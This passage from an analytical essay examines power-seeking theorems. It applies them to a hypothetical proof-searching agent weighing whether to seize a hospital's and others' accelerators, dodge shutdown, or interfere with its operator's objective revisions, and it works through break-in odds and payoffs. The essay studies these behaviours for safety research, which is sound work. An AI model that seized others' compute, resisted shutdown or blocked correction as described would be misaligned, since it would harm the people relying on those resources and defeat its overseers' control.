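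The theorems also don't distinguish stealing from buying, so someone who accepts Theorem 2 still doesn't know whether anybody has lost anything. If the agent commits money to a region and gets the use of an accelerator in return, it has gained a new resource, so the action is non-null. So is borrowing an idle payroll chip overnight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but they define seizing as taking actions that increase the agent's pool, which covers honest earnings as well as capture without the owner's consent.

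### What the model assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy and expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The assumptions matter more than the proofs:

- The agent knows what every action will do and can find the best plan, however many plans there are.
- It stands outside the world. No region contains its hardware, so by default nobody can switch it off.
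- Extra resources never hurt it. Whatever it doesn't commit stays in the pool indefinitely and needs no upkeep.
- It has no rivals that plan against it. Each region follows a fixed rule.
- Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool.
- Only the final state counts, so delay costs nothing.

Several of these assumptions remove a weak agent's reasons for restraint. In the facility, the operator's response to a break-in could reach the agent's own 100 accelerators, but in the model, what happens in the people's region can't directly change the state of the agent's region. People there can resist only by keeping some of the resources the agent commits to their region, in which case the plan isn't a cheap lunch. The upkeep assumption matters a great deal for chips because they wear out and depend on people to repair them. That problem needs separate treatment.

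Tarsney (2025) objects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results like these can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations, because they rest on substantial assumptions, such as separate regions and particular rules for how resources grow. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as proof of a general tendency. It matters less to somebody judging one facility, who can check whether the assumptions hold there.

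Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical program can maximize expected utility exactly, and that their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. They argue that if a perfect maximizer would strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough approximation that could work out how to do so probably would too. They also suspect that limited agents have further instrumental goals that their model misses, including acquiring computing power to think faster, which a perfect planner has no need to do.

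For the same reason, the model does not handle compute well. The authors suggest representing compute with a world in which the agent can act only once every hundred turns until it gets certain resources. They suggest that death could be represented by certain states of certain regions that permanently deprive the agent of every action that has an effect. They call both solutions ad hoc and would prefer a model in which the agent is part of its environment. The model can include other agents only if the agent can already predict how they will respond.

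### Whether plenty elsewhere is enough

Tipler expects AIs to leave the Earth for the rest of the universe, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere isn't enough to spare the Earth, because an agent that takes both the asteroids and the Earth ends up with more than one that takes only the asteroids. Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth as well uses more resources than it yields, and they consider that implausible. They cite estimates that a square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and that the biomass on an average square meter holds about 100 million joules.

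An accelerator that draws one kilowatt uses 86.4 million joules a day. At perfect efficiency, it would need all the sunlight that falls on about nine square meters, or it could use up the biomass on one square meter in little more than a day. Sunlight is the better source because it keeps coming, but collecting it could still mean covering land that people use.

The reply is sound if the agent can come back for the Earth later. In the model it can, because only the final state counts. The reply is less clearly sound for an agent that values early results, because machines sent to the Earth can't work in the asteroid belt at the same time. If every machine produces more in the belt, stripping the Earth isn't part of the agent's best plan. Tipler may then be right while the expansion lasts, but he gives no reason to expect it to last forever. People would also need the agent to be able to leave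 the Earth, which a program with 100 rented accelerators can't do.

In this model, the agent likewise trades with people as long as trade gets it more than force or other means would.

### What people lose when an objective leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how an agent's actions affect people, which the theorems leave out. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can name only some of them in the agent's objective. The person is better off with more of any attribute. All the attributes draw on shared, limited resources, so past some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

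Their first theorem is that if the agent's objective always rises with the attributes it includes, and the world settles into a final state, then every attribute left out is at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the world wouldn't have settled.

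Suppose the attributes in the facility are proofs, scans, forecasts and payroll, each measured by the number of accelerators that serve it. The agent has 100 accelerators for proofs, and the three human users have 300 each for scans, forecasts and payroll. People value each use, including proofs, at the square root of its number of accelerators, so each additional accelerator is worth less than the one before. The total value at the start is √100 + 3 × √300, or about 62.0.

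The agent's objective includes only proofs. As it takes accelerators evenly from the other uses, the total rises at first, because people wanted more proofs than 100 accelerators could give them. The total peaks at about 63.2, when each use has 250 accelerators, then falls to 31.6 when the agent has all 1,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their example of a recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimizes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total utility improves for a while and then drops quickly. In their simulation, people end up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the system optimizes.

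Their second theorem identifies when driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is bad for people. Optimizing eventually leaves people below a given level of utility if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute has a minimum low enough for that level. Conversely, if the first condition fails, there is some incomplete objective that the agent can maximize without bringing people's utility permanently below a certain level.

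The paper also gives a simpler set of sufficient conditions. The benefit of an attribute relative to the resources it uses never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, the benefits and resource use of different attributes add up, and each unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources. The facility example satisfies all of these, but its minimum is zero accelerators, so the loss stops when the total reaches 31.6. If the operator reserves 200 accelerators for each human user and the agent can't take them, the agent ends up with 400 and the total is 62.4, slightly more than at the start. An enforced reservation can therefore be better than an objective that includes the hospital but specifies its needs badly.

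### Remedies in the second model

One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is for the agent to keep constant every attribute its objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for people. In the full facility, this would protect the hospital but limit the agent to its 100 accelerators, because it couldn't get more without reducing something else.

Alternatively, people could revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, their best guarantee is to switch it off immediately, since it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. This approach works better if the agent is efficient, meaning it never wastes resources. People then name the attributes whose next unit does them the most good for the resources it uses. At the start those are proofs, and letting the agent take accelerators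 helps. But the operator has to revise the objective before the agent has taken more than 250, and has more time to do so if the agent moves slowly.

Combining the two does best in theory. At each revision, people name the attributes that would benefit most and least from extra resources, and the agent holds everything else constant. It might first even out proofs and payroll at 200 each, then proofs and scans at 250 each. Repeated revisions converge on 250 for every use, the best possible division. All of this requires that the agent not interfere with the revisions, but an agent that wants more proofs has a reason to interfere.

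The reviews that NeurIPS published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raise further doubts. One reviewer notes that keeping omitted attributes constant can be harmful in a changing world. If a tree grows and the objective doesn't mention its height, the agent has to keep cutting it back. The same reviewer objects that people can't tell which attributes matter most at the moment unless they know their whole utility function, and then they could give that to the agent. This objection is a little too strong for the facility, where the operator can see a growing queue of scans without being able to write down everything the hospital values. But it is a serious objection when nobody has thought of the attribute.

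Another reviewer notes that the proofs rely heavily on the assumption that every attribute always adds utility. The known search without a deadline violates the corresponding assumption about the agent's objective, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it.

Rohin Shah connects the two models in the Alignment Newsletter. He says an AI system whose objective leaves out something people care about will take the resources that supported that thing and use them elsewhere, which is the behavior Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized. But Shah also says he doesn't much like the picture of AI risk that both models assume, in which AI systems are utility maximizers with the wrong objective, though he thinks his is probably a minority view.

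Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that more of everything is better. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed objective over outcomes. For the result to be safe, the objective has to contain a minimum number of bits of information about what the designer wants:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × d

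Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a specified outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest average. The factor d grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million and d is 4 bits, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. A goal that a programmer can write in a line or two has far fewer.

Marklund and colleagues' basic theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are much more regular, since somebody who wants the hospital to work on Monday also wants it to work on Tuesday. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue, less rigorously, that the objective would probably still need a prohibitive number of bits. They propose limiting how hard the agent optimizes, for instance by keeping it close to a harmless starting policy. They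 prove that, under a mild condition, an agent limited in this way can do better than the starting policy even if its objective has few bits. In their model the catastrophe requires great competence, so the same agent is not dangerous when it acts at random.

### The 900 accelerators

To apply Theorem 2 to the proof-searcher, a judge needs to know how much better it would do with more accelerators and whether it could get them through a cheap lunch, which here means using spare accelerators of its own to take over others and then getting the spare ones back. In the uncertain search, if the agent's score u is its chance of finding a proof, then u is 0.393 with its own 100 accelerators and 0.993 with all 1,000. If a cheap lunch is also available, every optimal plan takes something.

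Without a deadline, the agent scores 1 on the known search whether or not it takes more accelerators. U(b) equals u, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Theorem 1 still applies if there is a compatible cheap lunch, and whether the agent takes anything depends on how it breaks the tie. With the 30-day deadline, every optimal plan gets at least 234 more accelerators, but some of those plans leave the other 666 alone.

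Slight care for people can do more here than in the Bit Universe. Suppose the agent running the uncertain search would lose 0.03 points for each human user it takes accelerators from, and that there are three such users with 300 accelerators each. If it takes from all three, it scores 0.993 − 0.09, or about 0.903. If it takes from two, it has 700 accelerators and scores 0.970 − 0.06, or 0.910, so it spares one user. Theorem 3 applies to this agent, since its total care of 0.09 is far below the 0.6 it could gain, and every optimal plan does take something. But because the last 300 accelerators add only 2.3 percentage points, a small amount of care is enough to protect one user, though the other two still lose their accelerators.

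The theorems give sufficient conditions for taking, not necessary ones, so the agent can be unsafe even when they don't apply. Suppose the operator can't stop a break-in but responds by confiscating the agent's original 100 accelerators. This isn't a cheap lunch, because the agent doesn't get back what it put in. Yet it would end up with 900 accelerators and a 98.9% chance of a proof, compared with 39.3% if it did nothing. If the operator instead recovers all 900 and confiscates the 100, the agent's chance falls to zero, and leaving the hospital alone is the better plan.

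## Judging agents whose objectives are unknown

So far the judge could write down what the proof-searcher values, but often nobody can write down what an agent values. A developer may train an agent on thousands of different tasks and sell it to an operator without either of them knowing what it ended up aiming for. The judge then has to use the agent's situation alone to predict what it will do.

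Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests judging an agent whose objective is unknown by counting how many of its possible objectives favor taking the 900 accelerators. If nearly all do, it hardly matters which one the agent has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most of the later dispute is about what we can infer from such a count.

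### Measuring what an agent could attain

Turner and colleagues use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions, which lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

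A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s onwards. It measures how well an agent in s can do by the standard of R. A judge who doesn't know R can take the average over many reward functions, which is how Turner and colleagues define POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward functions the judge considers possible. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of future rewards into a weighted average per step, which stays finite however patient the agent is.

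Suppose the agent in the facility can let the operator switch it off, keep to its own 100 accelerators, or take the other 900. Once switched off, it stays off. With 100 accelerators it can settle permanently into one of two states, and with 1,000 into one of four others. The judge knows nothing about what the agent values, so he draws the reward of each state independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The highest of k such draws averages k/(k + 1).

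| Choice | Final outcomes in reach | POWER afterwards | Chance of being best, very patient agent | Chance of being best, agent that counts only the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be switched off | 1 | 0.50 | 14% | 33% |
| Keep to the 100 | 2 | 0.67 | 29% | 33% |
| Take the 900 | 4 | 0.80 | 57% | 33% |

A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the seven final outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach four of them only by taking the accelerators. An agent that considers only the next step compares three states that are equally likely to be best, so it has no bias towards taking the accelerators.

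Temporary access to a resource gives an agent less POWER than permanent access. Turner and colleagues calculate the POWER of a state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state, from which it must return on the next step. With the same random rewards, the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. An agent that can use the payroll office's chips only every other night is in this position. It has more POWER than an agent with a single option (0.50), but less than one that can pick either state and stay there (0.67).

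Another of their results applies to rented compute. If the agent can move from one state to another and back in one step each, with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So a patient agent that can always rent the accelerators tomorrow gains almost no POWER by holding them today. It can gain much more if it might permanently lose the chance to get them, for instance if someone offers it a ten-year lease that it must accept now or never.

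### What "most objectives" means

The numbers in the table depend on how the judge draws the rewards. If he were certain that the agent valued only being off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main theorem avoids this dependence by comparing every objective with its rearranged versions.

One possible objective gives the agent one point for being off and nothing for any other outcome. Moving the point around the seven final outcomes produces seven objectives. One favors being switched off, two favor keeping to the 100 accelerators and four favor taking the rest. For every way of assigning a more complicated reward to the outcomes that favors keeping over taking, at least one other way favors taking over keeping, because the agent's options after taking include a copy of its options after keeping, under different labels.

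In general, let F(s) be the set of all the ways an agent starting in state s can distribute its future visits among the states. Suppose that F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) after we swap some of the state labels. Then for every discount factor and every initial distribution over rewards, at least as many rearrangements of that distribution give s higher POWER than s′ as give s′ higher POWER than s.

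A second theorem compares two actions the agent could take. Suppose the first leads to a part of the world that contains a copy of the part the second leads to, and no other action leads to either part. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, optimal policies also tend to lead to larger sets of final states.

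These theorems require that rewards attach to states and that the agent's policy is optimal. They also require a symmetry in the environment, in which the outcomes of one choice include a copy of the outcomes of the other. A judge can check for this symmetry. If the operator cuts the power after every break-in, taking the accelerators leads to one outcome and keeping to the 100 leads to two. The outcomes of keeping to the 100 then include the copy, so most objectives favor restraint. Most objectives nearly always disfavor being switched off, because a state that leads nowhere has a copy in almost any other branch.

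Even where the symmetry holds, the theorems don't give the size of the majority, so "at least as many" may mean a bare majority. They also don't imply that the people who build agents choose at random among rearranged objectives.

### Deciding which outcomes are different

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives an example in which counting objectives produces an odd result. The designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other branch, so most objectives favor going there. If Dreamland had ten final outcomes in the facility example, a very patient agent with random rewards would have a 62.5% chance of preferring Dreamland and a 25% chance of preferring to take the accelerators, even though the accelerators would be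 exactly as useful as before.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, both of which weaken their case. They can argue that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike, but then they can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is one state among many. Or they can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to remove the danger.

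I think the first response is correct for an agent that values only its own output, even if the judge doesn't know which outputs it values. Two states with the same output must get the same reward, and most rearrangements break that rule. Ten dream states with no output therefore count as one state, as do four states that follow a seizure and differ only in which of the hospital's scans fail.

So the judge should count outputs. Taking the 900 accelerators gives the agent more options only if it can produce something with 1,000 accelerators that it can't produce with 100. It usually can, because 1,000 accelerators can run every program that 100 can, and can finish some that would take too long on 100.

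Thorstad also objects to the assumption that we know nothing about the designers. They choose rewards for a purpose, so counting all rearrangements of those rewards shows only what would happen if they used no judgment. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values rank another option above helping, but nobody would conclude that an agent with even moderate moral motivation is likely to hurt her.

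This example, like Thorstad's point about robbing a bank, doesn't apply to an agent that has no moral motivation, but the point about designers does. If the designers rewarded the agent only for proofs it found on its assigned accelerators, the judge should count only the objectives that such training could plausibly produce.

### Applying the count to trained agents

No real program computes an optimal policy for a whole data center. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli therefore dropped the requirement that policies be optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a parameter. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if changing the parameter can switch its choice from A to B.

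One example procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't maximize anything, but it is retargetable, and five of the six settings lead to B. Another procedure chooses A whatever the parameter is, so it isn't retargetable. The general result is that retargetable procedures end up in the larger set of outcomes for most settings of the parameter.

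The operator can test this. If the agent runs jobs only on the accelerators assigned to it, whatever task it gets, then it resembles the procedure that always chooses A as far as seizing compute is concerned, and the theorem doesn't apply. If some tasks or some rewards in training would lead it to break into the hospital's account, the theorem may apply. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, in which case most rewards would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs a separate argument.

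In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) include the training process in their model. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume the agent learns one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

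The facility shows how this could happen. Rewarding the agent for proofs constrains how it ranks the outcomes it encountered in training, but may leave open how it ranks new ones. If being off is one new outcome among many, few of the goals that fit its training rank being off first. But a real training process may make some of these goals far more likely than others, and counting the goals doesn't show which ones. Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not want more than its 100 accelerators.

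Turner himself has warned against reading too much into such results. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. *The Veto Variable* still treats power-seeking as established in the settings where researchers can currently prove or measure it: optimal policies with symmetric distributions of rewards, learned goals under the training assumptions, and reinforcement learning in small gridworlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. I would put more weight on that open question than on the established results, because a data center resembles none of those settings.

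In his 2026 paper, Thorstad gives a reason to expect better goals from advanced systems. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, so it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

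That is decent evidence that the model can recognize a monstrous plan, but weak evidence about what an agent would do if it controlled a facility and were considering a less obviously monstrous plan, such as delaying the payroll by a day.

### Whether the bias extends to compute

The theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad calls this kind of gap "premise shifting" because the argument for catastrophe depends on a claim about resources, but the theorems establish one about options.

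Gallow addresses the question about resources directly by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents these desires by giving each possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given amount above it as below it. From these assumptions, Gallow proves that in a single choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

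This is true even of compute if the agent can't decide later how to use it. Suppose that taking the 900 accelerators raises the chance that a certain proof exists at the end of the month from 20% to 70% and changes nothing else. An agent with a random desire is equally likely to prefer a world with the proof, and take the accelerators, or a world without it, and leave them alone. An agent that can decide later what to run can use the accelerators for something else if it doesn't want the proof.

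Gallow does find three biases. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose the numbers for all worlds come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about Sia's expected utility for act A then has the standard deviation

σ × √(Σ P(W | A)²)

where P(W | A) is the probability Sia gives to world W on the supposition that it does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. This is σ if the result of the act is certain, about 0.71σ if two worlds are equally likely and about 0.32σ if ten are. A larger spread makes an act more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. A break-in could end in a dozen different ways, while keeping to the 100 accelerators is fairly predictable, so this bias favors leaving the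 hospital alone.

Gallow also proves that, with n acts, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being Sia's choice, which is 25% for three acts. But this result and the bias against chance both rely on letting Sia care about the act itself as well as its results. If an agent cares only about its output, and can have proof A for certain, proof B for certain or a coin toss between them, the coin toss can never be strictly the best choice. A judge who knows that an agent cares only about its output can therefore rule out some choices that Gallow has to leave open.

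Sia's second bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and would certainly pick a if it changed its desires first. If it keeps them, it will pick whichever it prefers now. Sia therefore compares three possible worlds, one where it changes its desires and picks a, and two where it keeps them and picks a or b. If the values it assigns to these worlds all come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

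The third bias is towards having more choices later. Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all, there is a 90% chance that today's isn't the one Sia wants most. So Sia will probably wait.

Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. To show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive, he gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it gets the same choice again. When Sia's desires are random, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of its possible plans begin with playing.

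This example is a good argument against a general drive to survive, but it doesn't reassure me about compute. A break-in that could get the agent wiped, but would give it many more choices if it worked, has the same structure as the roulette. Gallow's result is also closer to that of Turner and colleagues than his conclusion suggests, since both find a bias towards later choices. Not every resource provides more choices, but accelerators usually do because they can run many different programs.

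### When more options come at a price

One inequality holds for every objective. Let A be the set of plans that the agent can carry out now, and let B contain all of those plans and some new ones. Then

highest expected utility in B ≥ highest expected utility in A

because the best plan in A is also in B. If somebody gave the agent 900 accelerators with no strings attached, the best result it could attain would never get worse. It would get better only if one of the new plans beat all the old ones.

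Acquiring the accelerators may not be worthwhile, even if having them would help the agent. An agent that breaks into the hospital's account gives up the plans that needed the operator's trust or the time it spends on the break-in, and it may fail. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, agrees that real agents rarely if ever gain options without giving any up.

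Tarsney describes a choice between a safe position and a gamble on a more powerful one. Let u be the value of the safe position and u₁ the value of the powerful one. With probability p the gamble fails, and the agent ends up with something worth u₀. It should gamble if

(1 − p) × u₁ + p × u₀ > u, or p < (u₁ − u)/(u₁ − u₀).

In the uncertain search, having all 1,000 accelerators raises the chance of a proof from 39.3% to 99.3%. If failure means no proof, the proof-searcher should accept any risk of failure below about 60% to get them. If it already had 900 accelerators and wanted the last 100, it should accept only a risk below 0.44%. In the known search without a deadline, it should accept no risk.

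If the objective is unknown, the judge can ask how many objectives would favor the gamble. Tarsney considers this the most interesting next calculation but doesn't attempt it, because it requires well-motivated assumptions about the objectives and the risks. The calculation is easy for the facility if we use the simple random rewards from earlier. Suppose a very patient agent can keep to its 100 accelerators and reach either of two final outcomes, or it can attempt a break-in. If the break-in works, the agent can choose among four other outcomes. If it fails, the operator switches the agent off.

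The chance that both of the agent's safe outcomes are worth less than some value v is v². Averaging this over the possible values of the gamble gives the share of objectives that favor the break-in:

2/3 − (8/15)p + (1/5)p²

This treats the value of being off as random too. If being off is worth nothing to the agent, the share is (2/3)(1 − p)².

| Risk that the break-in fails | Share in favor, value of being off random | Share in favor, being off worth nothing |
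|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 62% | 54% |
| 20% | 57% | 43% |
| 50% | 45% | 17% |

If the value of being off is random, most objectives favor the break-in until the risk reaches about 36%. If being off is worth nothing, most favor it only until the risk reaches about 13%. An agent that values only its own output belongs in the last column, unless it has already finished that output and can count on the output surviving. A different set of outcomes would change the percentages, but in any such example the majority shrinks as the risk grows.

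Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller downsides in acquiring resources, and so would be more willing to pursue them. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume the downsides are small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is strong if the agent might dislike break-ins for their own sake, but weaker if the agent is indifferent and the only downside is lost output. An indifferent agent loses less output as it gets better at avoiding detection, which moves it up the table.

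### What power can and cannot predict

Tarsney examines how much of the thesis survives these objections. Like Gallow, he considers an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about how they are distributed. The judge treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any set of preferences, and assumes that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the different outcomes.

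If one position offers every range of probabilities that another does and others too, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that compute could extend the range in this way, because it can make an agent more effective at pursuing its goals. He admits that this is an idealization. For example, more accelerators don't help an agent that wants its facility to use as little electricity as possible.

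However, Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising the chance of a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 from ruling out an outcome it doesn't want and 1/2 from raising the chance of the one it wants. A judge who doesn't know which kind of agent this is can't tell which option it will take.

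The agent in the facility might face a similar choice between a backup power supply and more accelerators. If it is satisfied with almost any result as long as it doesn't lose its data, it will prefer the backup. If it wants one very difficult proof, it will probably prefer the accelerators. A judge who doesn't know the agent's objective can't predict its choice just from knowing that both options would make it more powerful.

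An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With nearly any objective, an agent would prefer that to having little influence, unless it already expects to do very well or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. Where many agents compete and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis. The agent in the facility is in this situation, so the judge learns more from the odds of a successful break-in than from counting objectives.

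Tarsney does not settle when an agent that seeks power also has to take it from others. In his example of power that nobody has to lose, a group is ordering pizza and everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each member could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order.

Accelerators don't work like that when people are using them. Suppose the people who run the hospital can provide any of four services with their accelerators but only one without them, and their objective is unrelated to the agent's. With the same random rewards as before, the agent's POWER rises from 0.67 to 0.80 when it takes the accelerators, while theirs falls from 0.80 to 0.50, even though the two objectives don't conflict.

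## Comparing the costs of taking, buying and leaving compute

An agent that would do better with 1,000 accelerators than with its own 100 has several ways to get them. It can seize the 900 that people use, rent them, pay for new ones, or decide that none of this is worth the trouble. To predict its choice, a judge has to compare the net gains:

net gain = value of the compute obtained − cost of obtaining it − expected loss from how others respond

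An indifferent agent leaves people's accelerators alone only if getting them would bring no net benefit to its best plan. Building new accelerators lets the hospital keep its own, but it is slow. If the agent's search takes 100 days, accelerators that arrive in a year are no use to it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the proof-searcher's objective gives it one point per accelerator, so we can measure every gain and loss in accelerators. If it uses 50 accelerators' worth of computing on a break-in that gets it 80, it gains a net 30. An agent with diminishing returns would stop acquiring accelerators sooner, given the same losses.

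### Taking from the weakest first

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans works out the costs of seizure in a simple model of a "jungle" economy, where power decides who gets what. He takes the idea from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds f(s) resources. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Using strength costs nothing, and the weak can't band together.

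Gans adds an AI to this economy. In his Proposition 1, the AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than every person and would still gain from the last unit of resources. The 100-day search without a deadline does not meet the second condition, because extra accelerators do not raise its score.

Whether the last unit is useful can depend on technology. A paperclip factory has no use for wood until somebody finds a way to make paperclips from it. Gans shows that the AI would invest in such research until spending one more unit makes only one more unit usable. Similarly, if the proof-searcher's program couldn't run on some of the hospital's chips, the agent might first spend computing time adapting the program.

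Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is already strong. But an AI that somebody has just switched on has no special means of taking anything, so Gans gives strength a price. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and the AI chooses y to maximize what it has left:

resources held by everybody weaker than y − c(y)

Under Proposition 2, the AI takes everything if either of two conditions holds. The first is that every increase in strength brings in more than it costs (f(s) > c′(s) for every s). The second is that the resources gained at each level never grow faster than the marginal cost (f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for every s), and the last increase in strength still brings in more than it costs (f(1) > c′(1)).

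In the facility, suppose people's 900 accelerators are spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and reaching strength y costs ky² accelerators. The proof-searcher's net gain is then

900y − ky²

As the agent's strength y increases, it gains accelerators at a constant rate of 900, while the cost of strength rises at a rate of 2ky, which reaches 2k at maximum strength (y = 1). If k is below 450, both of Gans's conditions hold and the agent takes everything. If k is above 450, the agent stops at y = 450/k.

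| k | Strength reached | Taken from people | Spent on getting strong | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| 400 | 1 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| 1,800 | 0.25 | 225 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 4,500 | 0.1 | 90 | 45 | 45 |

People always lose more than the agent gains, because some of what the agent takes goes toward making it strong. Gans similarly argues that people lose everything in the paperclip story because the AI puts enough resources into becoming the most powerful agent, even though some of those resources never become paperclips.

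The agent also has to carry out each step with the resources it already holds. Gans's AI starts with none, so it needs to get the weakest people's resources without using up any of its own. He notes that philosophers usually imagine it persuading people or trading services with them at this stage. The proof-searcher has an easier start because it can use some of its own 100 accelerators.

However high k is, the agent in the table takes something, because the first bit of strength requires almost nothing. But a real break-in puts the agent's own accelerators at risk. Suppose k is 4,500, so that seizure would bring in 45, and any theft has a 50% chance of leading the operator to confiscate the agent's original 100. The expected loss of 50 is greater than the gain of 45, so the agent leaves people alone.

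The model also rules out coalitions, although the users of a data center usually share an operator who defends all of them. If a shared defense puts everybody at strength 1, the agent must either give up k to take all 900 accelerators or take none. It takes none if k is above 900. If k is 600, it takes all 900, for a net gain of 300, whereas it would have taken only 675 if people had defended themselves separately. A shared defense therefore protects everybody if it is strong, but it can be worse than separate defenses if a single break-in opens the whole facility.

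### Whether the agent would trust a helper to do the taking

Gans also argues that such an AI would choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that becoming stronger requires one whose goal is to accumulate power. To seize the hospital's accelerators, the proof-searcher would have to switch on a power-seeking AI.

The proof-searcher would then have the same control problem that people have with AI. The new AI would have different interests, would want more resources than the proof-searcher and everyone weaker have, and would become stronger than the proof-searcher. It would put everything it could get, including the original 100 accelerators, into gaining more power. The proof-searcher can foresee this, and it prefers some proofs to none. This leads to Proposition 3, that no AI will switch on a power-accumulating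 AI unless it is one itself. The proof-searcher can still safely switch on a research AI, because a research AI has no strength and can't stop the proof-searcher from withholding resources.

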